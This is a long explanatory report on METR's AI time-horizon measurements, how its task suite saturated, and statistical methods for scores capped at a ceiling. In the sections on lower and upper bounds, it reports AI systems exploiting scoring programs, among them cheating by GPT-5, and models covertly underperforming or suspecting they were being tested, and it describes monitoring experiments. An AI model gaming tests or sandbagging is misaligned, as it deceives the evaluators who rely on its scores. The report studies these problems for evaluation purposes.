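# Forecasting AI progress when the best systems exceed what capability tests can measure

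## How task suites measure capability, and where the scale ends

Developers and outside evaluators find out what an AI system can do by setting it tasks and counting how many it completes. A task suite is a fixed set of such tasks, each scored pass or fail. Every suite has a ceiling, a level of ability above which its scores no longer separate a strong system from a stronger one, usually because too few of its tasks are hard enough. A suite is saturated when the best systems score at or near its ceiling. The most closely watched suite belongs to METR, a research nonprofit. METR converts a system's results into a time horizon, which is the length of task the system is expected to complete at a stated rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled human needs. In May 2026, METR warned that its suite could no longer reliably measure the strongest systems.

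Forecasters depend on these measurements, extending the trend in them to predict when AI will reach some later level. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's suite the best one available for that purpose, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Companies that build the most advanced systems need similar measurements to tell whether a new system has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company's published safety framework requires stronger safeguards.

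### From timed people to a fitted curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which measures a task's difficulty by its human time, meaning how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Picking out the shell script from a list of four file names takes about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-card code that makes a financial backtesting tool run 30 times faster.

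To get these times, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally receive the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than the ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the calculation excludes failed attempts. If METR has no usable time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.

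The AI system then attempts the same tasks. According to METR's standing results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first connect the system to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its step-by-step work, and adjust this set-up on a small separate group of tasks. Evaluators call the effort to get a system's best performance elicitation, and if it is done poorly, the system's score will be too low. METR then runs the system several times on every task in the main suite (six on the current description, typically eight in earlier work), and a program scores each run. Reviewers check suspicious runs by hand, in case the system passed by exploiting the scoring program. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

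METR now has a human time and a success rate for each task, and success rates fall as human times grow. It summarises the fall with a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks down towards zero on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability that the system completes a task, and t is the task's human time. For each system, METR chooses the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty, which works well for a suite whose tasks run from seconds to more than a day.

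METR groups tasks that are close variants of one another into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of sixteen counts four times as much as a single task instead of sixteen times. To estimate the margin of error, it uses a bootstrap, in which a computer draws task families at random from the suite, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve to each draw. The 95% confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Kwa and colleagues took the general approach from item response theory, which uses statistical models to estimate task difficulty and test-takers' ability together, but they fixed each task's difficulty in advance based on how long it takes humans.

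Claude Opus 4.6, a model that the company Anthropic released in early 2026, shows how the formula behaves. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, put h for this system at 11 hours 59 minutes. The same note implies an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, and the two figures together give a slope b of roughly 0.6 with natural logarithms. The arithmetic is easier in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, since the formula then reduces to (h/t) raised to the power b. Rounding h to 12 hours:

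| Human time of the task | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 52 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 hour | 4.4 to 1 | 82% |
| 4 hours | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| 12 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 30 hours | 0.58 to 1 | 37% |

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. Solving (12/t)^0.6 = 4 for t gives an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours.

The curve is shallow. Doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by only about a third, and the predicted success rate falls by 13 percentage points between 12 and 30 hours. The point where such a curve crosses 50% can therefore shift by many hours if the system does slightly better or worse on a few long tasks. This matters much more when a suite has only a handful of long tasks than when it has plenty.

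### What a time horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours. It does not mean that a system can work unattended for that long. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer steps and often write code in one go. A system also cannot reach a long horizon by doing short tasks one after another. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and reserves the longer ratings for work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces.

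The 50% success rate is also easy to misread, because it reflects both which tasks the system can do and how consistently it does them. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer therefore can't hand a system every task below its horizon and expect it to succeed. In a January note on the measure's limits, written by one of the original paper's main authors, METR (2026) adds that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The suite is too small to measure horizons at 99%, which would take something like 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length.

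A horizon is also a poor guide to how well AI can do most jobs. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work, METR applied the same method to visual computer use and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. The January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Even within software, METR times people who are new to the problem, more like new freelancers than established staff. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained that code. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a success test that a program can apply, and much paid work has neither.

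### Why the suite has so few long tasks

METR used Time Horizon 1.1 for the readings that reached the ceiling. This version of its task suite replaced the original in January 2026 and raised the number of tasks from about 170 to 228. The tasks come from three collections. SWAA supplies 66 single-step tasks that take a person seconds, HCAST supplies 157 software tasks that take from about a minute to about 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplies five machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. No task exceeds 30 hours, and only 19 take a person more than eight, according to Cotra's (2026) *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that five take 16 hours or more.

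Money is much of the reason. METR's January note calls both building tasks and timing people on them "super expensive", and says the team did the least work needed for a sound result. Even so, the original paper drew on more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR typically collects about four human attempts per task. At that rate, a 30-hour task would require about 120 hours of professional labour, and much of it might yield nothing, since only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the original paper succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian find that METR relies on an expert's estimate of the human time for 29% of the tasks in the current suite. The January note says that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, so the human times are weakest for the tasks now most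 needed to measure the best systems.

Suitable long tasks are also hard to find. Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, argues that human work becomes easier to divide the longer it gets. Nobody could usefully share out the debugging of a single failing test, but a team would normally split a month-long software project into parts, so a month-long "task" may turn out to be several shorter ones. According to the January note, test designers mostly build tasks that are just out of reach of current systems and that they expect systems to manage in a year or two. A suite built this way soon becomes too easy when progress is fast.

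### How the readings reached the top

For most of the measure's history, the best systems were far below its ceiling. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in the spring of 2025. Over that period, the best horizon doubled about every seven months. The margins of error were about a factor of two in each direction, which hardly affects a trend of several thousandfold growth.

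The error margins widened with Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025, while it was still using the original suite. METR estimated the system's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January note's author took that interval at face value and claimed to have no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Time Horizon 1.1 followed within weeks and added more long tasks, but this helped little. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated".

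Opus 4.6 arrived two and a half months after its predecessor. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, after correcting a fitting mistake that had inflated recent results (other reasonable curves would lower the figure further). The top of that interval is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve rather than on results from tasks that long. The raw results show more clearly how little room remained in the suite. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 completed 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four reliably.

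The reading also led Cotra to raise an earlier forecast. In January 2026, Cotra had extended the trend and predicted a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would exceed about 15 hours. By early March, Cotra thought this was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours, but doubted that METR could build the tasks needed to measure it.

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, during a limited period in March. On 8 May 2026 it published the result as "at least 16 hours" instead of an exact estimate, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It explained that the suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, so measurements in that range are unstable and less meaningful than those where the suite has better coverage. The same day, it added a general notice to its results page: "Measurements above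 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

The interval for Mythos Preview lies inside the one for Opus 4.6, but that does not make the two systems indistinguishable. Both face the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard selection would shift both scores in the same direction. METR maintained that the suite could still distinguish a much more capable system from the best public ones. The 16-hour line is therefore where METR stopped trusting the size of the differences between scores, though scores can still rise beyond it.

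METR added no further systems to the Time Horizon 1.1 chart after Mythos Preview. In October, Nguyen and Fithian still thought it difficult to extend the suite past 30 hours. In November, METR published its next set of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). For these measurements, METR had added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

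## Censored, truncated, noisy or biased: what a score at the ceiling still tells us

A forecaster could read METR's "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview as a limit the system has passed or as a rough estimate of its ability, and each reading gives a different trend. Statisticians have exact terms for the ways a measurement can go wrong near the end of its scale.

### The four conditions

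All four terms describe how a recorded value relates to a true value. For time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian define the true value by treating METR's tasks as a sample from a larger population of similar tasks. They write p(t) for a system's average success rate on tasks in that population that take humans time t. The true 50% horizon is the t at which p(t) equals one half, and METR's published figure is an estimate of it.

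A value is censored, or top-coded, when the case stays in the data but the record shows only that the value is at least some limit. A sample is truncated when cases beyond the limit are missing altogether, often with no record of how many there were. A noisy value has an error that varies between measurements but averages zero, so the average of many measurements is close to the truth. A biased value is off in a consistent direction, which the analyst may or may not know, and averaging more measurements of the same kind does not remove the error.

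Suppose five systems have true horizons of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 hours, and the limit is 16 hours:

| Condition | Recorded horizons, in hours |
|---|---|
| Exact | 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 |
| Censored | 2, 5, 10, at least 16, at least 16 |
| Truncated | 2, 5, 10 |
| Noisy | 3, 4, 9, 26, 36 |
| Biased (all halved) | 1, 2.5, 5, 10, 20 |

The median of the exact list is 10 hours. Censoring doesn't change it, because the top two systems are still known to be above it. Truncation lowers it to 5 hours, and the shortened list doesn't show that any systems are missing. Noise lowers it to 9 hours, and a second round of measurements would give a different median. Bias also lowers it to 5 hours, even though the list has the right number of systems, and no values are marked as unreliable.

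Censoring, truncation, noise and bias often occur together, as they do in METR's data on how long tasks take people. METR has only a few attempts per task, so the times are noisy. ErnestScribbler finds that accounting for this uncertainty widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%. If a person gives up on a task after six hours, the time is censored, because the task would have taken that person longer. METR leaves such attempts out, which comes close to truncation, and ErnestScribbler finds that taking them into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. In its January note, METR accepted that including them would lengthen the tasks, but argued that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. The times may also be biased in an unknown direction. ErnestScribbler calculates that if they are consistently off by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons move by a factor of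 2.3 up or down.

### Off the scale at Chernobyl

On the night of the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, the dosimeters available to staff went off the scale. They could show at most 1,000 microroentgen per second, or 3.6 roentgen per hour (the roentgen is an older unit of radiation exposure). Grigori Medvedev, a nuclear engineer who had once worked at the plant, recounts in *The Truth About Chernobyl* (1991) that its managers gave the radiation level as 3.6 roentgen per hour. Close to the wrecked reactor, the true level was thousands of times higher. The plant's head of civil defence used an instrument with a much higher limit, but it also went off the scale, and the director dismissed it as faulty.

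The correct reading was "at least 3.6." The managers dropped "at least," which turned a censored value into an exact one that happened to be reassuring. Recording Mythos Preview's horizon as 16 hours would be the same kind of mistake. However, a needle off the end of its dial shows that the radiation exceeds the limit, whereas METR's result does not quite show that the horizon exceeds 16 hours.

### Why a horizon near 16 hours is a mixture

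METR's 95% interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, so the model's true horizon could be well below 16 hours. A value strictly censored at 16 hours would rule that out. "At least 16" describes METR's best estimate, and 8.5 hours is the better figure for an analyst who needs a lower bound that the model very probably exceeds.

The result is a mixture because the suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, while the logistic curve has a value at every length, so the fit can produce a horizon whether or not the suite has tasks that long. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether AI lets companies write software they used to buy, reports a fitted horizon of 17.4 hours for the highest system on METR's chart, with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

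Those two figures imply a slope b of about 0.8 in METR's formula. With that slope, the curve gives a success rate of 47% on 20-hour tasks. If the horizon were twice as long, about 35 hours, the rate would be 61%. Over five 20-hour tasks, that difference adds up to less than one extra success. Cotra's count of long tasks implies that 14 take between eight and 16 hours. If 11 hours is typical of those, doubling the horizon would add fewer than two successes among them. Different results on two or three long tasks could therefore be all that separates a system with a 17-hour horizon from one with a 35-hour horizon.

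This makes the estimate noisy. It may also be biased, because the true success rate may not follow a logistic curve at lengths the suite barely covers, and because the human completion times are least reliable for the longest tasks. The estimate is censored because the suite lacks tasks that a much stronger system would probably fail.

The 80% horizon of 3.1 hours avoids part of the problem because it lies well inside the range of task lengths, but it is not a separate measurement. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, and according to the January note, better results on the hardest tasks can lower the 80% horizon. If a system improves only on long tasks, the curve flattens and may cross 80% at a shorter task length.

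### What a perfect score shows

If a system passes every run of every task, a longer horizon always makes the observed results more probable. With a slope of 0.6, like that of Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of 100 hours implies a 67% chance of success on a 30-hour task, 1,000 hours implies 89%, and 10,000 hours implies 97%. The best fit is therefore an infinite horizon. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a closely related fit, in which the slope is fixed and only the curve's position can move, has a finite solution only if the results include both successes and failures.

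Fitting software may still return a finite horizon for a perfect score, because some programs penalise extreme values (regularisation), which would stop the estimate from growing forever. The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 concerned regularisation. The finite estimate would depend on how strong a penalty the analyst chose and would add no information about the system beyond the task results. A perfect score is censored, so the correct way to record it is as a lower bound.

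The five longest tasks show what that something is. Let p be the system's true success rate on tasks of 16 hours or more, and suppose the five are independent draws from the population of such tasks. The chance of passing all five is then p multiplied by itself five times. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

p⁵ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

With any success rate below 55%, a system would pass all five less than one time in twenty. A perfect score therefore shows, at 95% confidence, a success rate of about 55% or more. That is just enough to put the 50% horizon above 16 hours. Four passes out of four would give a bound of 47% and fall short, and four out of five would give only 34%. Higher success rates take many more tasks to establish:

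| Success rate to show at 95% confidence | Straight successes needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

The last row agrees with METR's own estimate of about 300 tasks for a 99% horizon.

METR runs each task six times, but a perfect score on the five longest tasks is weaker evidence than 30 independent successes, which would raise the lower bound to 90%. All runs of a task share its difficulty, which Zhao models explicitly, so a system that passes once will probably pass again. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs by one system on one task were all passes or all failures. The figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and the fitted success rates were correct. Repeated runs help to establish how reliably a system solves those five tasks, but they reveal much less about how it would do on a sixth task.

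The tasks may not be independent either. METR sorts its 228 tasks into 79 families, and if two of the five longest belonged to the same family, they would provide less evidence than two independent tasks. In the worst case, the bound would fall from 55% to 47%, the same as for four passes out of four. METR also did not pick the tasks at random, and the January note describes the wider population as "not super well-defined". The 55% bound applies to 16-hour tasks of the kind METR builds, which may be easier or harder for AI than other work that takes people the same time.

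### Broken tasks and missing systems

A system that fails only broken tasks presents the opposite problem, because its score looks like an ordinary measurement. Suppose two of the five longest tasks contain faults that make them impossible to pass. Even a system of unlimited ability can then pass only three, which puts the lower bound on its success rate for those five tasks at 19%. If it passes everything else, the fitted curve still crosses 50% at a finite length, as though the failed tasks had been too hard for it. The faults bias the estimate downward, and running the tasks again will not reduce that bias. The January note gives a more extreme example, in which faults hold every system to 98% and METR would therefore estimate every system's 99% horizon at zero.

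Evaluators can find some faults in a task by having a person complete it. But according to ErnestScribbler, no human succeeded at some of METR's tasks, and METR rated those with a rough estimate. When an AI system fails one of them, a pass/fail record doesn't show whether the system lacked the ability or the task was faulty.

An analyst can also truncate a sample after the measurements are made. Malo and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithm of the best systems' horizons against their release dates. They leave out any system with a horizon above 16 hours, following what they describe as the source's own rule, and find a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days. They disclose the omission, and it may not have mattered much yet because Mythos Preview is the only system on the chart above the limit.

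The rule of deleting high estimates would do more harm if METR kept adding systems. If it added ten, each with a true horizon of 16 hours, noise would put some of the estimates at 12 hours and others at 22. The analyst would keep the low estimates and delete the high ones, which would make progress look slower than it was. Keeping every system in the data and marking the high estimates "at least" avoids this, and statisticians have methods for fitting a trend to such records.

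Systems can be missing from a chart for reasons unrelated to their ability. On its results page, METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent systems without time horizons, and says that it has limited capacity and does not offer a complete record. Gaps unrelated to ability make a fitted trend less precise but don't bias it. If METR skipped systems because they were too capable for its task suite to measure, the data would be truncated at the top, and a trend fitted to the rest would be too shallow.

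### When a score is a lower bound

The calculations so far take passes and failures at face value. Whether a score works as a bound depends on which of the two an evaluator can trust. A lower bound needs genuine passes, and an upper bound needs genuine failures, so most problems damage one and spare the other:

| Problem | Effect on the score | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system exploits the scoring program | Too high | Fails | Holds |
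| Training covered similar tasks | Too high for other work | Holds only for the suite's tasks | Holds |
| Poor elicitation | Too low | Holds | Fails |
| The system holds back | Too low | Holds | Fails |
| Broken tasks | Too low | Holds | Fails |
| Too few hard tasks | Stops rising | Holds | Weak or absent |
| The system suspects a test | Unknown | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The most direct threat to a lower bound is a system that exploits the scoring program, for example by altering the tests meant to check its code. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. METR now also uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs for its reviewers. With so few long tasks, one missed case can change the bound substantially. If a system appears to pass all five of the longest tasks but exploited the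 scorer on one, the correct bound is 34% instead of 55%.

Training can weaken a lower bound even when the system doesn't cheat. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that the best systems had reached in 2025. The topics of those tasks are public, so a developer could raise its system's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. The January note makes the broader point that developers can train a system on anything a program can score, which makes it hard to build program-scored tests that don't overestimate real-world performance. In these cases the system can do the tasks it passes, but the passes are weaker evidence about other tasks of the same length, because the suite no longer represents them.

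Any error in the human times also affects a lower bound in hours. If the times are wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, a bound of 16 hours could be 7 hours or 37. According to METR's results page, the times are probably too long, because the people METR hires are new to each problem.

### When a score is an upper bound

Safety decisions often need an upper bound on capability, because the developer wants to show that a system cannot do something dangerous. By the same arithmetic in reverse, a system that fails all five of the longest tasks has a success rate below about 45% on such tasks, at 95% confidence. This bound holds only if the system tried and had a fair chance to succeed.

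Giving a system a fair chance means eliciting its abilities well. After the runs, METR checks whether the system had a large enough budget of tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes. This check can show that a particular failure was unfair, but it cannot rule out a better set-up, and a user who finds one later will get more out of the system than the evaluator did. An upper bound on a system's ability therefore holds only for the level of effort the evaluator put into elicitation.

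It is harder to establish that a system was not deliberately underperforming. METR judged this unlikely in its GPT-5 assessment, partly because of an AI review of the system's reasoning. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to much more capable systems would take considerable work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model reviewed another's actions for signs that it was pursuing a second task on the side. The accuracy of detection depended on the relative strength of the two models, which is a reason for caution because an evaluator may have no stronger model to review the strongest system available.

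Later evidence makes it less safe to assume that systems give full effort on tests. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Suspecting a test does not in itself lower a capability score, and might even make a system try harder. The score may therefore be biased in an unknown direction, and widening a confidence interval for sampling error does not address that bias.

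Finally, the tasks must be hard enough for the system to fail, and a saturated suite has few such tasks left. As with Opus 4.6, the upper end of the interval for Mythos Preview (55 hours) depends on the shape of the curve, not on failures at that length. If a system passes every task, the evaluator has no upper bound, even with perfect elicitation and full effort.

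## Estimating a trend from top-coded scores

Analysts estimate a doubling time from METR's chart by plotting the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. With logarithms to base 2, each unit on the vertical axis is one doubling, so a line that rises a quarter of a unit per month means a doubling time of four months. The usual fitting method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from the points. It requires an exact value for every point, so it can't use a reading of "at least 16 hours" as it stands. An analyst can treat the reading as exactly 16 hours, leave the point out, switch to a method that handles lower bounds, or report only the range of growth rates consistent with the readings.

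### Entering the limit as the value

Suppose the best horizon doubles every four months, and a suite records everything from 16 hours upward as 16:

| Month | True horizon (hours) | Recorded (hours) | Line fitted to the record (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 24 | 64 | 16 | 26 |

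The fitted line rises by five doublings in 28 months, which gives a doubling time of 5.6 months instead of 4. Adding more top-coded scores makes the error worse. If three more systems arrive over the next year and the suite records each as 16, the estimate lengthens to 9.4 months, and it would keep lengthening however fast AI improved.

Amemiya (1982), in *Tobit Models*, a survey of regression with limited data, reports a simple correction by the econometrician William Greene. It amounts to multiplying the doubling time by the share of readings below the limit. Greene's proof requires the explanatory variable, here the release date, to be normally distributed, and Amemiya warns against relying on the correction when it isn't. In the example, the dates are evenly spaced rather than normally distributed, and four of the seven readings are below the limit. The correction reduces the estimated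 doubling time from 5.6 months, which is too long, to 3.2 months, which is too short.

Environmental chemists have long had this habit at the low end of the scale. When a pollutant is too scarce for an instrument to detect, many laboratories record half the detection limit as if they had measured it. Helsel (2006), in *Fabricating Data*, reviewed two decades of research on the practice and concluded that it produces poor estimates, often hides real trends and sometimes creates false ones. A false trend can arise when instruments improve, because half the detection limit gets smaller and the record shows a falling concentration in water that has not changed. Similarly, if evaluators replaced a saturated task suite with a harder one every year and analysts entered each suite's limit for the best systems, the fitted line would reflect how quickly evaluators built harder suites.

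### Dropping the high readings

Leaving out every reading above 16 hours doesn't distort the trend in the table, because the remaining points lie exactly on the true line. Real systems scatter around a trend, so the same deletion removes the ones that happened to scatter upward. For example, four models released on the same date with horizons of 10, 14, 20 and 28 hours have a geometric mean of 16.7 hours. Without the two above 16 hours, the mean falls to 11.8 hours, which is half a doubling lower, or two months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

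How much deletion lowers the average depends on how close the trend has come to the limit. Write y for the logarithm of a horizon, x for the release date, a + bx for the trend, e for a system's distance from the trend, and c for the limit. The average of the readings that survive is then

E(y | y < c) = a + bx + E(e | e < c − a − bx)

(Amemiya gives the opposite case, with a limit at the bottom of the scale.) The last term would be zero if the analyst had removed no scores. After deletion it is negative, and it becomes more negative as the trend rises. If e follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the remaining scores average 7.8 hours when the trend is at 8 hours, 12.1 when it is at 16, and 14.1 when it is at 32, so two real doublings appear as less than one.

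The deletion rule that Malo and colleagues applied to METR's chart has probably had little effect on the estimated trend so far, because the one model it removed, Claude Mythos Preview, lay close to the trend line. Mythos Preview came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of 12 hours. At the growth rate they estimated, that horizon would rise to about 17 hours in two months, close to the one they report for Mythos Preview.

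An analyst can safely drop data points by release date. If the analyst keeps every system released before a cut-off date, whatever its score, the errors still average zero, provided that almost none of those systems scored near the test's limit. However, this excludes the newest systems, which are usually the ones a forecaster most wants to know about.

Statisticians also have a likelihood for data that omit all cases past a limit, but it is sensitive to wrong assumptions. Amemiya describes a calculation by the economist Michael Hurd in which the true average was −1 and only positive values were kept. The standard deviation was 0.5 for half the observations and 1 for the other half. An analyst who wrongly assumed the same standard deviation for all of them would estimate the average at −121, even with unlimited data. Much of the trouble comes from not knowing how many cases are missing. An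 analyst who keeps the high readings and marks them "at least" still knows how many cases passed the limit.

### A likelihood that accepts "at least"

*Estimation of relationships for limited dependent variables* (Tobin, 1958) models household spending on durable goods such as cars and appliances. Many households buy none in a given period, so observations pile up at zero, the bottom of the scale, and no straight line fits both these households and the buyers. Tobin's solution, which he applied to 735 American households, became known as the Tobit model because it resembles probit, an older model for yes-or-no outcomes.

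Turned over to suit a limit at the top, the model starts from the same line as before, y = a + bx + e, where e follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The likelihood is the probability of the whole record under given values of a, b and σ, and the Tobit estimate consists of the values that make it largest:

Likelihood = ∏ (1/σ) φ((y − a − bx)/σ) × ∏ [1 − Φ((c − a − bx)/σ)]

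The first product runs over the systems with exact readings. The fraction inside φ is the system's distance from the line in standard deviations, and φ is the height of the standard normal bell curve at that distance. Readings closer to the line contribute larger factors. The 1/σ makes a wider bell curve lower, which prevents an enormous spread from fitting every reading well. If all readings were exact, maximising this product would give the least-squares line.

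The second product covers the systems recorded as "at least 16 hours", for which c = log₂ 16 = 4. Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a point, so 1 − Φ is the probability that a system released on that date lies above the limit. The product doesn't include y because y was not observed for these systems.

The last system in the table is recorded as at least 16 hours in month 24. If σ is half a doubling, a trend line that passes through 8 hours at that date gives this reading a probability of 2%. The probability is 50% for a line through 16 hours, 98% for 32 hours, and almost 100% for 64 hours. The reading is therefore strong evidence against slow growth, but it barely helps distinguish a line through 32 hours from one through 64.

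Tobit recovers the true doubling time of four months in this example, but only because the four readings from the first year determine the line. The three censored readings are merely consistent with it. The record would be the same if progress had stalled in month 16 and the last three systems all had horizons of exactly 16 hours, or if their horizons had been 16, 200 and 5,000 hours, and Tobit would still return four months. A censored likelihood removes the distortion that comes from entering censored horizons as 16 hours or deleting them, but it can't detect a change of pace above the limit.

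### What the Tobit estimate depends on

With exact readings, the line fitted by least squares approaches the true one as data accumulate, even though the errors can have almost any shape and their spread can change over time. Amemiya explains that Tobit tolerates errors that are correlated from one observation to the next, but generally converges to a wrong answer if the errors are not normal or their spread changes. This is because censored readings enter the fit only through a probability, and the analyst needs the exact shape and width of the error distribution to turn that probability into a distance above the limit.

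Changing scatter is a current problem for estimating trends in time horizons, because METR's margins of error have widened as the best systems neared the ceiling. Suppose the trend has reached 32 hours and readings now scatter around it with a standard deviation of one doubling. About 84% of them will exceed the 16-hour ceiling. An analyst who assumes the half-doubling scatter of earlier years would estimate from that share that the trend is only 23 hours. When the trend is still below the ceiling, the same mistake makes it look higher than it is, because the extra scatter pushes more systems over the ceiling.

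The assumed shape of the errors matters most above the cap, where exact scores are not observed. Economists who study top-coded incomes have been able to test their assumptions about the hidden values. To protect privacy, the public files of the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, leave out the exact earnings of the best-paid people, and researchers estimate them from an assumed distribution, often a Pareto. Under a Pareto distribution, the average above any limit is a fixed multiple of that limit. It is 1.5 times the limit if the distribution's single parameter is 3, and twice the limit if it is 2. In *Using the Pareto Distribution to Improve Estimates of Topcoded Earnings*, Armour, Burkhauser and Larrimore (2016) used the government's internal files, where far fewer values are hidden, and found that earlier methods had systematically understated the missing earnings.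 Nobody has a less censored version of METR's results, so forecasters cannot check their assumed distribution for horizons above 16 hours in the same way.

School tests provide a direct measure of how much Tobit helps. Koedel and Betts (2009), in *Value-Added to What?*, took the mathematics scores of about 30,000 fourth-grade pupils in San Diego on a test with no visible ceiling. They imposed artificial ceilings on the scores, re-estimated how much each teacher or school had added to its pupils' results, and compared these estimates with those from the original scores. With the harshest ceiling, which gave about two-thirds of pupils the maximum score, school estimates from ordinary regression had a correlation of 0.78 with the originals. A Tobit model raised the correlation to 0.90. Most of the remaining gap is due to information that the ceiling destroyed. A more elaborate Tobit that modelled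 the changing spread did worse than the simple one, possibly because it estimated too many quantities.

Milder ceilings barely affected the results. Even when a quarter of pupils hit the maximum score, teacher estimates from ordinary regression still had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the original estimates. This is less reassuring for AI forecasting, because a teacher's estimate averages over many pupils, most of them well below the ceiling, while a forecast of AI progress relies on the few newest systems, which are the most likely to hit it.

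Koedel and Betts also doubt that Tobit would work as well outside their simulation, where they had set the ceilings and knew exactly where they were. On a real test, scores tend to bunch up gradually as pupils run out of hard questions. There may be no sharp cut-off, and guessing at one can bias the results substantially. METR's 16-hour line is not a sharp cut-off either. Koedel and Betts advise anyone whose test has a severe ceiling to find a different test.

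### Following the median

*Least Absolute Deviations Estimation for the Censored Regression Model* (Powell, 1984) presents a method that doesn't assume a shape for the errors. It uses the median, which censoring doesn't change as long as more than half of the values lie below the limit. An average, by contrast, depends on how far above the limit the hidden values lie.

Powell's estimator fits a line to the median system at each date. It picks the a and b that minimise

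∑ | y − min(c, a + bx) |

where every censored y takes the value c. The min holds the prediction at the limit wherever the line rises above it, so a system recorded at 16 hours costs nothing if the line passes through 20 hours at that date, and nothing if it passes through 2,000. That differs from the first method in this section, which punishes a line for every hour it rises above 16. Using absolute distances instead of squared ones makes the result a median line instead of an average one.

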